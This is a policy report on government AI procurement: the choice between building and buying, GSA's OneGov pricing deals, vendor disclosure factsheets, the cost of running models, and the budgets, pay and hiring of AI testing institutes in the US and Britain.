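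GAO thought it was too early to tell which route works best, so it did not recommend one. It found that agencies mostly bought AI as a continuing service, and that this is often preferable to buying a product, because someone has to keep checking the system's accuracy. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems said that the vendor's service affected their results more than the quality of its algorithms did. A senior GSA official compared the market to search engines in the early 2000s, and advised agencies not to commit themselves to a vendor that might fade as AltaVista did.

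Officials at all five agencies described the same six difficulties. They lacked technical experts, struggled to secure rights to data and intellectual property, and had to use purchasing procedures that were much slower than AI development. They also found it hard to define what they needed and turn it into contract terms, to test systems before and after buying them, and to work out what the systems would cost.

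The shortage of experts makes most of the other problems worse. VA officials buying a system to help with benefit claims said they struggled to set criteria for comparing bids because they had too little technical expertise. Officials at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, needed data scientists and security specialists to supervise a vendor after awarding the contract, and the shortage delayed their work. An agency without enough experts may have to rely on the vendor to explain both what the product does and how to judge it.

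Officials on Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure for the Army, said government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the cost of the computing they will need to run it for years afterwards.

VA officials wanted standard contract language for the whole government so that each team would not have to write its own. GSA issued an AI clause in the autumn of 2026, which drew both relief and concern (Will, *‘Hallelujah’*, 2026).

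Agencies could also learn from one another's purchases, but the four that GAO studied didn't systematically record what they had learned. VA retired its suicide-prevention system in January 2023 after deciding that it didn't improve enough on existing tools to justify the extra cost. Its officials wrote down no lessons, although these could have helped the teams working on VA's several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide.

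OMB wants agencies to share contract terms and good practice through an online library that GSA runs. None of the four agencies GAO audited required its staff to collect material for it. Officials at all four told GAO that they had been left to figure out AI purchasing on their own. GAO recommended that the agencies start collecting lessons, including from failed purchases, and reports that they all agreed.

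### OneGov

GSA launched its OneGov strategy in April 2025 to negotiate with technology companies on behalf of the whole federal government. That August, GSA (2025) announced that any agency could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1. A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that the previous price was $191 per user per year, which comes to $191,000 a year for an agency with 1,000 users.

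Other developers made similar offers. Six days later, GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would supply Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini. In September, GSA (2025) added xAI's Grok at 42 cents, the lowest price and longest term up to then.

Three of these offers came up for renewal in the autumn of 2026, with different results.

| Product | Opening price | What followed |
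|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency for a year | Half-price usage from October 2026 to the end of 2028 |
| Claude | $1, extended to the end of October 2026 | 40% off usage, with no minimum purchase |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency for a year | Two extensions, the second to 28 February 2027 |

OpenAI also dropped its platform fee and a monthly charge of $15 per user (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). GSA said the 27-month agreement would provide stable, discounted pricing. Google and GSA did not publicly explain the latest Gemini extension, which Will reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

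OpenAI and Anthropic have switched from a flat price to charging by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. An agency pays for the text its staff send to the model and the text that comes back. This can be cheaper than buying everyone a licence if few people use the chatbot.

It also makes budgets harder to plan. In *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, Wilkinson (2026) reported a warning from the research firm Gartner that vendors don't make clear how they count and bill tokens. Another firm, Forrester, said that a small number of heavy users can run up much of the bill. A discount on the price per token doesn't limit how many tokens an agency buys. Under the $1 deals, agencies had little financial reason to track their usage, and those that didn't track it now have to guess what the next year will cost.

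GSA credits OneGov with savings of nearly $1.7 billion, of which $1.4 billion comes from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees. That is $400 per employee, about twice the old yearly price of ChatGPT. If GSA measured the savings against earlier prices, it has probably counted much money that agencies would never have spent, since few would have bought full-price subscriptions for their entire staff.

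More than a million government employees gained access to OpenAI's product. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compared the AI offers with the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave the government after cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and warned that such gifts have a price. So far the price has been moderate. Agencies that had come to depend on the promotional offers now pay for usage, but they get large discounts, have no minimum spend and can choose among several suppliers.

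### Shared platforms: USAi and GenAI.mil

Through OneGov, an agency can buy one company's product at a good price. USAi, which GSA launched in August 2025, offers several companies' models on a single government platform. It was free for a year. In September 2026, GSA began charging agencies a platform fee plus the cost of their usage, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026).

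Bracken (2026), in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, reported GSA's argument for paying for USAi. Ryan Palmer, who leads the agency's AI architecture, said that a department working alone can spend months getting an authority to operate, the formal security approval a federal system needs before staff can use it. The department may then run a long trial of a model that newer ones have already overtaken, while other departments solve the same problems separately. GSA offers to do what Palmer called "the boring work" of purchasing and testing once for everybody.

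USAi also gives the government some control that an agency might not get on its own. GSA's contract terms limit how vendors can use their access to officials' chats, and GSA runs its own tests on the models. GSA chose to pay for usage rather than licences because it expected most employees to use the platform lightly.

USAi is much like Redbox in design, and it now faces similar commercial competition, because an agency can order ChatGPT through OneGov at half price without a platform fee. GSA has to persuade agencies that its approvals, its tests and the choice of models are worth the extra money.

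The Pentagon's GenAI.mil is larger, covering a workforce of about three million military personnel, civilians and contractors. It opened with Google's Gemini, and the department soon announced that it would add models from xAI and OpenAI. With several suppliers on one platform, the Pentagon can replace one without moving its staff to a new system, which is useful when relations with a supplier break down. Anthropic has been in a legal battle with the Pentagon during 2026, though Wilkinson reports that the company's relations with other parts of the government appear solid.

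### Britain's memoranda and Australia's trial

Britain signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Also in July, it announced an agreement with Google Cloud that included training for up to 100,000 civil servants, and in December it signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind. The memoranda are not legally binding, and a department still needs a contract to buy these companies' products. The Ministry of Justice, for example, arranged ChatGPT Enterprise for about 2,500 staff in October 2025. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for jobseekers on GOV.UK.

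The memoranda cover the use of AI in public services, investment in Britain, and cooperation between the companies and AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology negotiates with the same companies as a possible customer, a promoter of investment, and the parent department of AISI, which tests their AI. These roles can support one another, since a company that wants government business has a reason to cooperate with AISI. But they could also make ministers reluctant to press a company about a bad test result.

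A memorandum is a weak way to learn about a product. It can start useful conversations between engineers, but it gives officials no right to documents or test results. It may also help the company more than the buyer if the company learns what departments want before its competitors do.

Australia turned first to a vendor it already used. From January to June 2024, its Digital Transformation Agency trialled Microsoft 365 Copilot with more than 7,600 staff in over 60 agencies. The evaluators relied largely on surveys and interviews, so they learned a good deal about which tasks staff found the tool useful for, and much less about how it worked. That is a sensible way to decide whether to renew a licence, but a government couldn't learn from it why the tool makes a particular kind of mistake, or whether the next version will make it too. Australia has since planned its own chat tool, GovAI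 Chat.

### Why governments keep buying

The most obvious advantage of buying is speed. An agency that orders an established product under a framework agreement can give it to thousands of people without hiring any engineers. The Open Contracting Partnership recommends finished products when the need is common, technical staff are few and the deadline is short. It suggests customised or newly built systems for unusual needs, if the organisation has strong technical staff and enough time.

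Customers also tend to get new models soon after their release. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with GSA covered GPT-6 Astra, then one of the most capable models on the market. The vendor of a finished product adapts it to each new model for all its customers, whereas an in-house team has to adapt its software itself. The agency still needs to check that the new version does the agency's tasks properly.

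Security is expensive, and a large vendor can spread the cost over many customers. In the United States, the FedRAMP programme checks cloud services, and agencies can reuse its approvals. Google's OneGov deal includes cloud products approved at FedRAMP's High level, which is meant for the most sensitive unclassified data. The Air Force had to arrange its own security testing for NIPRGPT, but the Army still blocked the tool.

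A conflict of interest weakens these approvals, however. Dudley reported that cloud companies pay the "independent" assessors who verify their security claims. For a small agency with no security testers, relying on an approval may still be better than anything it could do itself.

### What vendors tell their buyers

A buyer who can't inspect a system has to ask the vendor about it. In 2023 a group of American state and local governments founded the GovAI Coalition, partly to get better answers from vendors. The coalition wrote a factsheet with 23 open-ended questions about what a system is for, what data the vendor trained it on, how well it performs and how the vendor manages its risks. More than 300 public bodies have used the factsheet, and the coalition publishes many of the completed ones in a searchable register.

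*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much buyers learn from vendors' factsheets. The team collected 39 factsheets that vendors had completed by October 2025, including some that were not public. Two researchers with expertise in AI evaluation scored the answers from one to three, using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

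The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether its answers were true or its product was good. Vendors did best at explaining what their systems were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. They did much worse on training data, where 22 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Ten vendors got the middle score, usually because they named the type of data but not where it came from or which people it covered. For instance, a permit-review company disclosed that it had trained its tool on past project files from municipalities but didn't say which ones, information that a city with unusual buildings or planning rules would want.

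The factsheets were no clearer about performance. Twenty-one of the 39 contained no results, and in 18 of those the vendor mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. Some other vendors gave numbers that buyers could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Without the test questions, nobody outside the company can tell whether 90% is good. Buyers also couldn't compare products, because no vendor reported results on a public dataset.

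Several vendors answered the performance question by citing business benefits. One reported that its product cut the time spent writing reports by 70 to 90 percent. That figure would be useful to a manager, but it doesn't measure how many of the reports were wrong.

The interviews help explain these answers. Because the register is public, vendors treated the factsheet partly as an advertisement, and one small company wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw it. Vendors also worried that competitors could copy their methods. Some expected that anything they gave a public body, even privately, would be released through a freedom of information request.

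Not all the buyers wanted technical detail. One city official told the researchers that it didn't matter how the AI was programmed, as long as it solved the problem. Others did want to know about training data and bias, but both sides acknowledged that public bodies may have no one who can interpret a detailed answer. Federal officials described the same shortage to GAO. The coalition mainly checks whether a factsheet is complete, and leaves each government to judge the quality of the answers.

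Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the factsheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. A vague answer can show an official what to ask next. When a vendor writes that human reviewers control for bias, the buyer can ask who the reviewers are, how many cases they see and how often they overrule the system. The researchers recommend that governments also use pilots, independent audits and their own tests, and that the coalition not certify products based on the factsheets alone.

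These results may not apply to all government purchases. The sample is small, and the vendors took part voluntarily. Those interviewed had no more than 200 staff and sold mainly to cities and counties. A national department negotiating a large contract can make detailed answers a condition of the sale and promise to keep them confidential. The researchers also volunteered with the coalition, which gave them a close view of how it works but made them less detached. Even so, vendors disclosed least about the subjects that matter most for evaluation, and larger companies share the incentives behind this.

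Putting more pressure on vendors would solve only part of the problem, because many of them don't know the answers. They build on models from companies such as OpenAI, and have no access to the training data or the inside of the model. Some used the factsheet to explain where their responsibility ended. Others suggested that the form should let vendors choose from a list of common models, since "everyone is using GPT". A city that wants to know what went into the model would have to ask the model's developer, with which it may have no contract.

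## Choosing between building and buying, layer by layer

Officials who decide to build an application still have to decide where the model comes from, whose computers run it, who controls the records and who writes the tests. It can make sense to build one of these and buy another. The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 called for a consistent framework for such choices, one "that evolves over time" (Sanchez-Graells, *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*).

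### A starting point for each layer

A manager can take a default for each layer and then look for reasons to depart from it.

| Layer | Where to start | What could change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Rent it from a cloud provider that has security approval | Records that may not leave government premises, or heavy use all day long |
| Model | Pay for access or download open weights | A language or legal system that the available models handle badly |
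| Application | Buy for common office work, build for unusual tasks | The six questions below |
| Data layer | Keep control of the records and of who may search them | Very little, unless the records are already public |
| Test tools | Write the test questions in-house and use free scoring software | Too few staff, in which case similar bodies can write them together |

Few agencies have good reason to train a model from scratch. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, draw on two public projects that some of them helped to lead: Switzerland's Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. The Singapore team trained its first models from scratch, mainly to learn how, but also because the licences of open models such as Meta's LLaMA-1 ruled out commercial use. When models with better licences appeared, the team trained those further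 on Khmer, Burmese, Lao and other languages that the originals covered poorly.

This saved a great deal of computing. One SEA-LION model with 70 billion parameters took about 76,000 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one specialised chip running for one hour), while the Apertus model of the same size took about 6 million. Switzerland had two reasons to go further that a ministry in need of a chatbot does not have. It had just opened a supercomputer with 11,000 suitable chips, and the Apertus team wanted to show that developers could train a capable model openly while respecting the rights of data owners.

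Test questions are the cheapest layer to build, and an agency can reuse them whichever product it chooses.

### Six questions about the application

The choice between building and buying depends largely on how specific the task is to the agency. GSA's *AI Guide for Government* recommends that offices doing an agency's distinctive work concentrate on building, because commercial products may not fit and relying on a vendor for a core function is risky. Offices with ordinary business needs can usually buy, but they still need staff who can judge the products.

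Swindon Borough Council in England has its own tool for an unusual task, turning documents into Easy Read, a simplified format for people with learning disabilities. The tool produces a page for less than 10p, compared with an average of £120 from a standard service, according to Socitm's *Easy Read AI solution*. The 10p can't include the 15 minutes that a member of staff spends on each document, but the saving is still large. The council also released the tool as open source, according to the Local Government Association's *Swindon Borough Council*.

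Sensitive data affect where the model runs more than who writes the application. Lu and colleagues point out that some vendors sell a dedicated copy of a model, which can run inside a government-approved cloud. A department with confidential records may still be able to buy. If no vendor meets the security rules, the department has a good reason to build, but it should ask how long that reason will last. For both Redbox and NIPRGPT, it was gone within about two years.

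The number of users matters because a team costs roughly the same whether it serves 500 people or 50,000. Managers should count the people who will use the tool regularly, who may be far fewer than the people on the payroll. However, when tens of thousands of officials share a task, vendors usually want to sell tools for it too, which weakens the case for building.

Officials who have stopped building mainly cite how fast commercial products are improving. Gary Owen, chief operating officer of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, said that a home-made tool "would almost be obsolete" by the time his agency rolled it out, and that the debate was settled in favour of buying (FedScoop, *Federal IT leaders rarely build tools amid workforce gaps, private-sector partner push*). He is probably right about general software, but many federal agencies still build some of their own tools, so other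 officials evidently disagree. A team can check its own case by counting how many of the features it planned a year ago are now sold by a vendor.

An agency should also ask whether it could replace the vendor if the company failed or dropped the product. Buying is fairly safe when several similar products are on sale, but if there is only one specialist supplier, the agency has more reason to build, or at least to obtain the source code. The cost of leaving a vendor depends heavily on the contract.

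Finally, someone has to maintain the tool in its third year. The UK Government (2025) tells departments in its AI Playbook to have staff for day-to-day maintenance and to know how they will update a system and eventually close it. This work can be substantial. New Jersey launched an AI assistant for state employees in 2024, and its developers rebuilt it "from the ground up" about two years later, according to StateScoop's *New Jersey releases upgraded AI assistant for state employees*.

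An agency should not build a tool alone if only the person who wrote the prototype could maintain it, even if the other answers favor building. Richard Dunwoodie of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service told the same panel as Owen that he had people capable of building tools but was "not getting any more people". US federal agencies have lost nearly 265,000 workers since January 2025.

The answers will often conflict. An agency may have a specialized task and sensitive data, but only 200 users and no one to maintain the software. It could commission a system or look for similar bodies to share one with. A small internal prototype can help because, as GSA notes, it shows at which stage the agency needs a vendor.

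### When building pays for itself: an illustrative sum

The prices in this example are illustrative. Suppose a department employs 12 people to build and run a chat assistant, at £120,000 each, or £1.44 million a year in total. It also pays a model provider £2 per user a month. A commercial licence would cost £20 per user a month.

Each user therefore saves the department £18 a month, or £216 a year. Dividing £1.44 million by £216 gives about 6,700, the number of users at which building costs the same as buying. In general:

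users needed = yearly cost of the team ÷ (12 × (monthly licence price − monthly cost of model use))

| Licence per user a month | Saved per user a year by building | Users needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | £216 | About 6,700 |
| £10 | £96 | 15,000 |
| £5 | £36 | 40,000 |
| £2 or less | Nothing | Building never breaks even |

The number of users needed depends heavily on the licence price. Cutting the price from £20 to £5 multiplies that number by six. Below £2, the department would lose money on every user it moved to its own tool, so no number of users could cover the cost of the team.

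Such prices may not last long. Lu and colleagues warn that vendors can withdraw "teaser rates" once a department depends on them, and the nearly free OneGov offers did give way to charges for usage. A manager should therefore compare costs over several years. A department with 10,000 users is well above the break-even point at £20, so building would be cheaper if that price applied from the start. But if each licence is free for the first year and then costs £20 a month, three years of buying cost £4.8 million, compared with £5.04 million for building.

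In theory, the cheapest plan is to accept the free year and build afterwards, for £3.36 million. This works only if the department can assemble a capable team as soon as the offer ends. Lu and colleagues use the term "capability debt" for the growing difficulty of catching up after a government has put off learning to build. They suggest small early investments, such as pilots and test sets, to keep the option of building open.

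New Jersey wrote its own website and chat interface, and bought access to OpenAI's GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud. In Route Fifty's *How New Jersey’s AI assistant saves the state time and money* (2025), Dave Cole, then the state's chief innovation officer, put the cost at about $1 per user a month, compared with $20 for a commercial plan. With 14,000 users, he estimated that this saved more than $3 million a year.

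But $1 a month for 14,000 people comes to $168,000 a year, enough to employ one or two engineers, so the figure probably covers the model and hosting but not most of the staff. New Jersey would still spend less than it would on $20 monthly licences if its team cost less than about $3.2 million a year. With $5 licences, the limit would be about $670,000.

The tool is cheap to run partly because most people use it lightly. The New Jersey Innovation Authority reports on its code page that more than 20,000 users had sent 1.3 million prompts by June 2026, or about 65 each in roughly two years. Much of this cost advantage disappears where vendors charge by usage instead of by licence.

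### What the sum leaves out

The example assumes that 12 people can both improve the tool and keep it running. Lu and colleagues note that the large providers often replace or withdraw model versions within months to about a year. Adapting the tool to each change may leave the team little time for anything new. The team must also get the security approval that a vendor may already have. Buying also involves work that is easy to overlook, because someone has to manage the contract and train staff.

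The comparison leaves out two benefits of building. The team learns how to test models and what they cost to run, and it can use that knowledge on the next purchase. A department that could plausibly build its own tool may also get a better price from vendors. With 40,000 users, each £1 off the monthly licence fee per user saves £480,000 a year, a third of the team's pay. No public accounts show how often departments get such a discount, so a manager shouldn't count it before a vendor offers it.

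Quality can outweigh all of these. If an hour of an official's time costs £30, the £18 monthly saving is worth 36 minutes. A commercial product that saves each user 36 minutes a month more than the in-house one is therefore worth its licence fee, however many users there are. The reverse is also true, and a department can find out which product saves more time only by trying both on the same work.

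### Options in the middle

A department can write its own application and connect it to several vendors' models. This makes it easier to change supplier and lets its developers compare the models on the department's own work before choosing. The developers can also start from existing code. New Jersey adapted the first version of its application from a Microsoft sample program and the second from LibreChat, an open-source chat interface. A thin application like this still faces the competition that ended Redbox, so it needs some feature that the vendors' own chatbots lack.

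Running an open-weight model on government computers gives more control. Britain's Department for Business and Trade did this for analysts working on confidential material such as trade agreements and consultation responses. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the models ran on Amazon's cloud, in a private network cut off from the public internet. The department controlled the network and the data but rented the hardware. Fifteen people took part in the first trial, which had no critical problems. Cost was one of the biggest difficulties, so the department shared the machines between projects and tried to fit larger models onto smaller machines.

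These machines pay off only if they are busy. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) puts the hardware for Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at $60,000, and its capacity at about 253 million tokens a month, based on continuous use for eight hours a day, 22 days a month. If a vendor charged $10 per million tokens, the same work would cost about $2,500 a month, and the hardware would pay for itself in two years, before electricity and staff. At $1 per million tokens, it would take nearly twenty. Most departments are therefore unlikely to save money by running a model themselves. Their reason to do so is confidentiality, or the freedom to keep and inspect one version.

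Small bodies can share a tool that a larger one builds. In 2025 i.AI offered English councils Minute, which records meetings and drafts notes. Twenty-two councils took part, with more than 400 users, according to the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government*. Minute cost less than £3 per user a month to run, and half the infrastructure cost was fixed, so the cost per user should fall as more people join.

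Each council still did its own data protection and equality checks on the shared software, and 41% took more than a month, even though they could copy one another's forms. When the association asked how they would like to continue, 41% of the councils wanted central government to host Minute, 23% preferred open-source code that they could run themselves, and none chose a commercial host. These councils had applied to try a free government tool, so their answers don't show that councils in general reject vendors. Several of them lacked the staff to run open-source code.

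The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) has since taken over the work. Its *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) describes a version for housing officers that can record on a phone during a home visit and work without a signal. The developers hope to have about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year. At the prices in the example, 1,000 users would save £216,000 a year, less than the pay of two team members. Many more councils would need to join before the tool paid for itself. If the trials go well, the ministry plans to open it to all English councils from spring 2027 at the earliest.

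### What British officials said about building locally

English councils deliver most everyday public services, but few can employ a team of engineers. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and specialists between June and August 2025 about AI in local services, with a focus on children with special educational needs. One interviewee cited a government review that found only 2% of local public-sector staff had a digital, data or technology background, compared with 6% across the public sector.

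The interviewees were unhappy with what they could buy. One said that councils were "sort of at the mercy of vendors", who took their feedback but might not act on it promptly. Another described a very small number of specialist suppliers that wanted to add their own AI to existing products and charge for it. Some councils had responded by building tools for particular children's needs, and interviewees thought these usually fitted local work better.

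They also recognised that many councils couldn't do the same. A council with no developers may have the greatest need for an alternative to its supplier but the least ability to build one. Interviewees suggested that the Local Government Association or national government could develop a publicly owned system for everybody, though they worried about its cost and whether people would trust a government-controlled AI. Others favoured partnerships, and one reported that councils working with universities were moving faster.

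Councils may struggle to justify either building or buying. One official said that the return on investment was "really hard to prove", because AI tends to save staff time but leave the budget unchanged. Lyu and colleagues found that councils were adopting tools partly out of anxiety about falling behind. Their study is based on 17 interviews, too few to show how common these problems are, and they present it as illustrative. Still, the councils that tried Minute described the same shortage of technical staff.

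### How the choice goes wrong

New York City built a chatbot to answer legal questions, spent more than $600,000 on it and shut it down because its advice was unreliable. Lu and colleagues think a good commercial model, answering only from approved documents, might have been safer. A manager who tested the chatbot on a set of legal questions with checked answers would have seen this kind of failure early.

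Other in-house AI projects fail more slowly. They lose regular users after a vendor adds the same feature to software those users already have. Engineers spend most of their time copying features of commercial products. Only one or two people know how to release a new version, and it becomes an emergency when a model provider announces that it will withdraw a model.

The signs of a bad purchase are different. Staff copy text out of the product to finish the part of the job it can't do. The vendor takes months to answer a request for a change that matters only to government. When the tool makes a mistake, nobody in the agency can explain or reproduce it. Many licences go unused, but the agency renews them all because no one has worked out what a replacement would cost. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Planning and procurement strategy tips* warns that the price of a pilot can be a poor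 guide to the cost at full scale, since many vendors charge by use.

An agency can also fail to choose between building and buying, leaving staff to find their own tools. One interviewee in the British study had seen more than a thousand users a month reach ChatGPT from a council's network, and others described staff pasting confidential case notes into public chatbots. Such use suggests that staff need a tool and don't have one they like. An agency may also struggle to do either. Kiersten Schiliro, a senior technical adviser at the FBI, told the FedScoop panel that the bureau could do less in-house than before and that tight budgets also made it harder to outsource.

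Lu and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance what would make them reconsider the choice, such as a change in a vendor's prices or a big improvement in open-weight models. The department in the example could agree to recalculate whenever the licence price changes, and to plan for the tool's closure if regular users stay below 6,700 for six months. It would then have time to move people's work out of the old tool before switching it off.

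## Finding the people: hiring, secondment and contracting out evaluation

Even a government that buys finished products needs some people who understand AI, and GAO found that US agencies don't have enough of them. A government can hire such people, borrow them from companies and universities, or pay a contractor to do the work.

### Which skills carry over

An engineer who has built a government chatbot can do part of the work of testing a frontier model, but only part.

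| Skill | Building a tool | Buying well | Testing frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Write and maintain the application | Check that a product fits existing systems | Write the software that runs thousands of tests |
| Statistics and measurement | Compare one version with the next | Question a vendor's accuracy figures | Judge whether a test measures what it should |
| Red-teaming | Look for security holes | Check the vendor's security claims | Break safeguards and hijack AI agents |
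| Product management | Find out what users need | Turn the need into requirements | Rarely needed |
| Contracts and negotiation | Arrange model accounts and hosting | Central to the job | Agree terms of access with developers |
| Machine-learning research | Useful for adapting a model | Useful for judging technical answers | Essential |
| Chemistry, biology and cyber operations | Rarely needed, apart from security testing | Rarely needed, apart from security testing | Essential |

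Statistics is probably the most portable of these skills. A statistician can tell a department whether the new version of its system beats the old one, and can ask a vendor what "90% accuracy" means. CAISSI's Applied Systems team checks whether tests are valid and studies how much AI helps people at work, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

The red-teaming an agency does on its own chatbot overlaps less with CAISSI's than the shared name suggests. The agency mostly tests whether an intruder could get at its files. CAISSI's Agent Security team also looks for ways to hijack AI agents, corrupt their data or persuade a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

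Building office software, such as a tool for public consultations, teaches staff almost nothing about biology, chemistry or offensive cyber work. Evaluators need that expertise to judge, for example, whether a model's answer about a toxin would really help someone make it. IFP, a think tank in Washington, expects CAISI to develop tests in these fields with departments that already have the experts, such as Energy and Homeland Security.

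Building and testing can also compete for the same engineers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call technical staff AISI's most critical asset, warn against overstretching them, and advise AISI not to lead the adoption of AI in public services. If they are right, a government that asks its frontier testers to build tools as well could lose evaluation capacity.

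### Budgets and headcounts

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million and reported that AISI had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gave the US center's budget as $10 million, about an eighth of Britain's.

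Both comparisons imply that AISI has $80 million to $90 million, so they differ only in the American figure. The lower American figure is the up to $10 million that Congress gave CAISI for the 2026 financial year. The higher one adds $5 million, half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that IFP says covers 2025 and 2026. The centre can't count on the loan after that, so $10 million is the better guide to its regular income.

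To estimate what CAISSI would need, IFP put the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, added 10% to the staff bill for overheads, and then added 10% of that total for contracts and 8% for computing. On those assumptions, $15 million pays for about 33 people. IFP thinks CAISSI needs $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it, which would pay for about 185 people. These numbers are rough because IFP used one salary for everybody, from administrators to senior scientists.

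Both governments have proposed more money. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in 2027, close to the $26 million that IFP thinks a minimal version of the centre would need. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI. The annual increase depends on how long the money has to last.

The budgets understate AISI's advantage. It has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, while IFP's estimate assumes that CAISSI will pay for computing from its own budget.

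The larger team also has more published results. Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for several 2026 models listed multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is an imperfect measure, because developers decide what goes into those documents and in June the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments.

The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but its headcount is hard to compare with AISI's because it employs many lawyers, economists and policy specialists. As well as examining models, it enforces the EU's AI Act and promotes European AI. Canada's AI Safety Institute is smaller. The government launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million for five years, and part of its research goes through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. This lets a small institute reach more specialists than it could afford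 to employ, though it can't redirect academics at short notice when a new model is released.

### Pay and the rules for hiring

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security Researcher* advertisement offers £85,000 to £135,000, depending on seniority. About half is an ordinary civil service salary, and the rest is a "technical talent allowance". At the middle level, the salary before the allowance is £55,805, close to the £54,415 that the institute's *Strategy Lead* advertisement offers someone who knows how Whitehall works. The most senior researchers can earn more than the bottom of the £100,000 to £162,500 range for the institute's director in its *Director AISI* advertisement.

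The ordinary US federal pay scale goes up to $195,200 in Washington, according to IFP's 2025 figures. AISI's £135,000 is roughly $180,000, so Britain did not build its larger team by paying more than the US government. Both pay less than the companies they recruit from. IFP thinks CAISI would need to pay its senior researchers and team leaders more than the normal maximum, which special hiring powers at NIST already allow.

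Britain made it easier for AISI to hire quickly. Civil servants are normally hired through fair and open competition, but the law allows the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, to make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. The Commission has acknowledged in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* that the civil service "simply struggles to recruit" in AI. AISI asked for help in 2024 because it wanted people who were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the arrangement that followed.

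The Commission gave AISI "class approvals", which let it appoint several people without seeking permission for each one. The agreed conditions cover the type of role and how AISI assesses candidates, including technical and behavioural interviews. AISI has to report its appointments, and the Commission publishes the senior ones. The first approval covered a small number of people, but the Commission increased the number as AISI's reporting improved. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

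The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 senior appointments that AISI made this way between April and October 2025. They include heads of testing and alignment, a chief information security officer, and several research and software engineers, all at a pay level that the civil service normally reserves for directors.

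All 15 appointments were for 24 months, so AISI will have to replace the first appointees in spring 2027 or find another way to keep them. Hiring quickly without open competition also makes it easier to favour people the existing staff already know, which is why the interviews and the published list matter.

AISI can also recruit more widely than CAISSI. It may be able to offer roles to people of any nationality, subject to security checks, according to its recruitment page *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*. CAISSI employs only US citizens and expects them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. On 30 September 2026, none of its six teams was hiring.

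The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft bill from June, would let the American centre appoint up to 15 experts outside the usual federal hiring and pay laws, with salaries up to the rate set for the Vice President. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, which on IFP's assumptions would pay for about 44 people, so those 15 experts could make up about a third of the staff.

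The US and Britain also borrow staff. US agencies can lend staff to one another, and universities and some other organisations can lend experts to the government. IFP regards these loans as stopgaps. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs a programme that brings in private-sector technologists for short periods. One of them spent six months leading work on a strategic roadmap at the Government Digital Service. A secondment that short can help with a defined project, but someone brought in to test frontier AI models might spend much of it waiting for security clearance and learning the test software.

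### What happens when the politics change

A government can take years to assemble a technical team and lose it in a weekend. On 1 March 2025, GSA closed 18F, its in-house digital consultancy, and dismissed about 90 people. Since 2014, 18F had built software for other agencies and taught officials how to buy it, partly through a guide to reducing the risk of technology contracts. Agencies that had relied on 18F lost experienced builders and expert buyers at the same time.

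Nine months later, the Trump administration announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists for roughly two years each. That was more than ten times as many people as 18F had employed. Apple, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed to take part, and partner companies could lend managers to the government. But new recruits don't know why an agency's past contracts went wrong, and with two-year terms they may leave soon after they learn.

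CAISI has continued its technical work but has not kept its leaders. In April 2026, the government appointed Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it, and the White House removed him four days later. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job.

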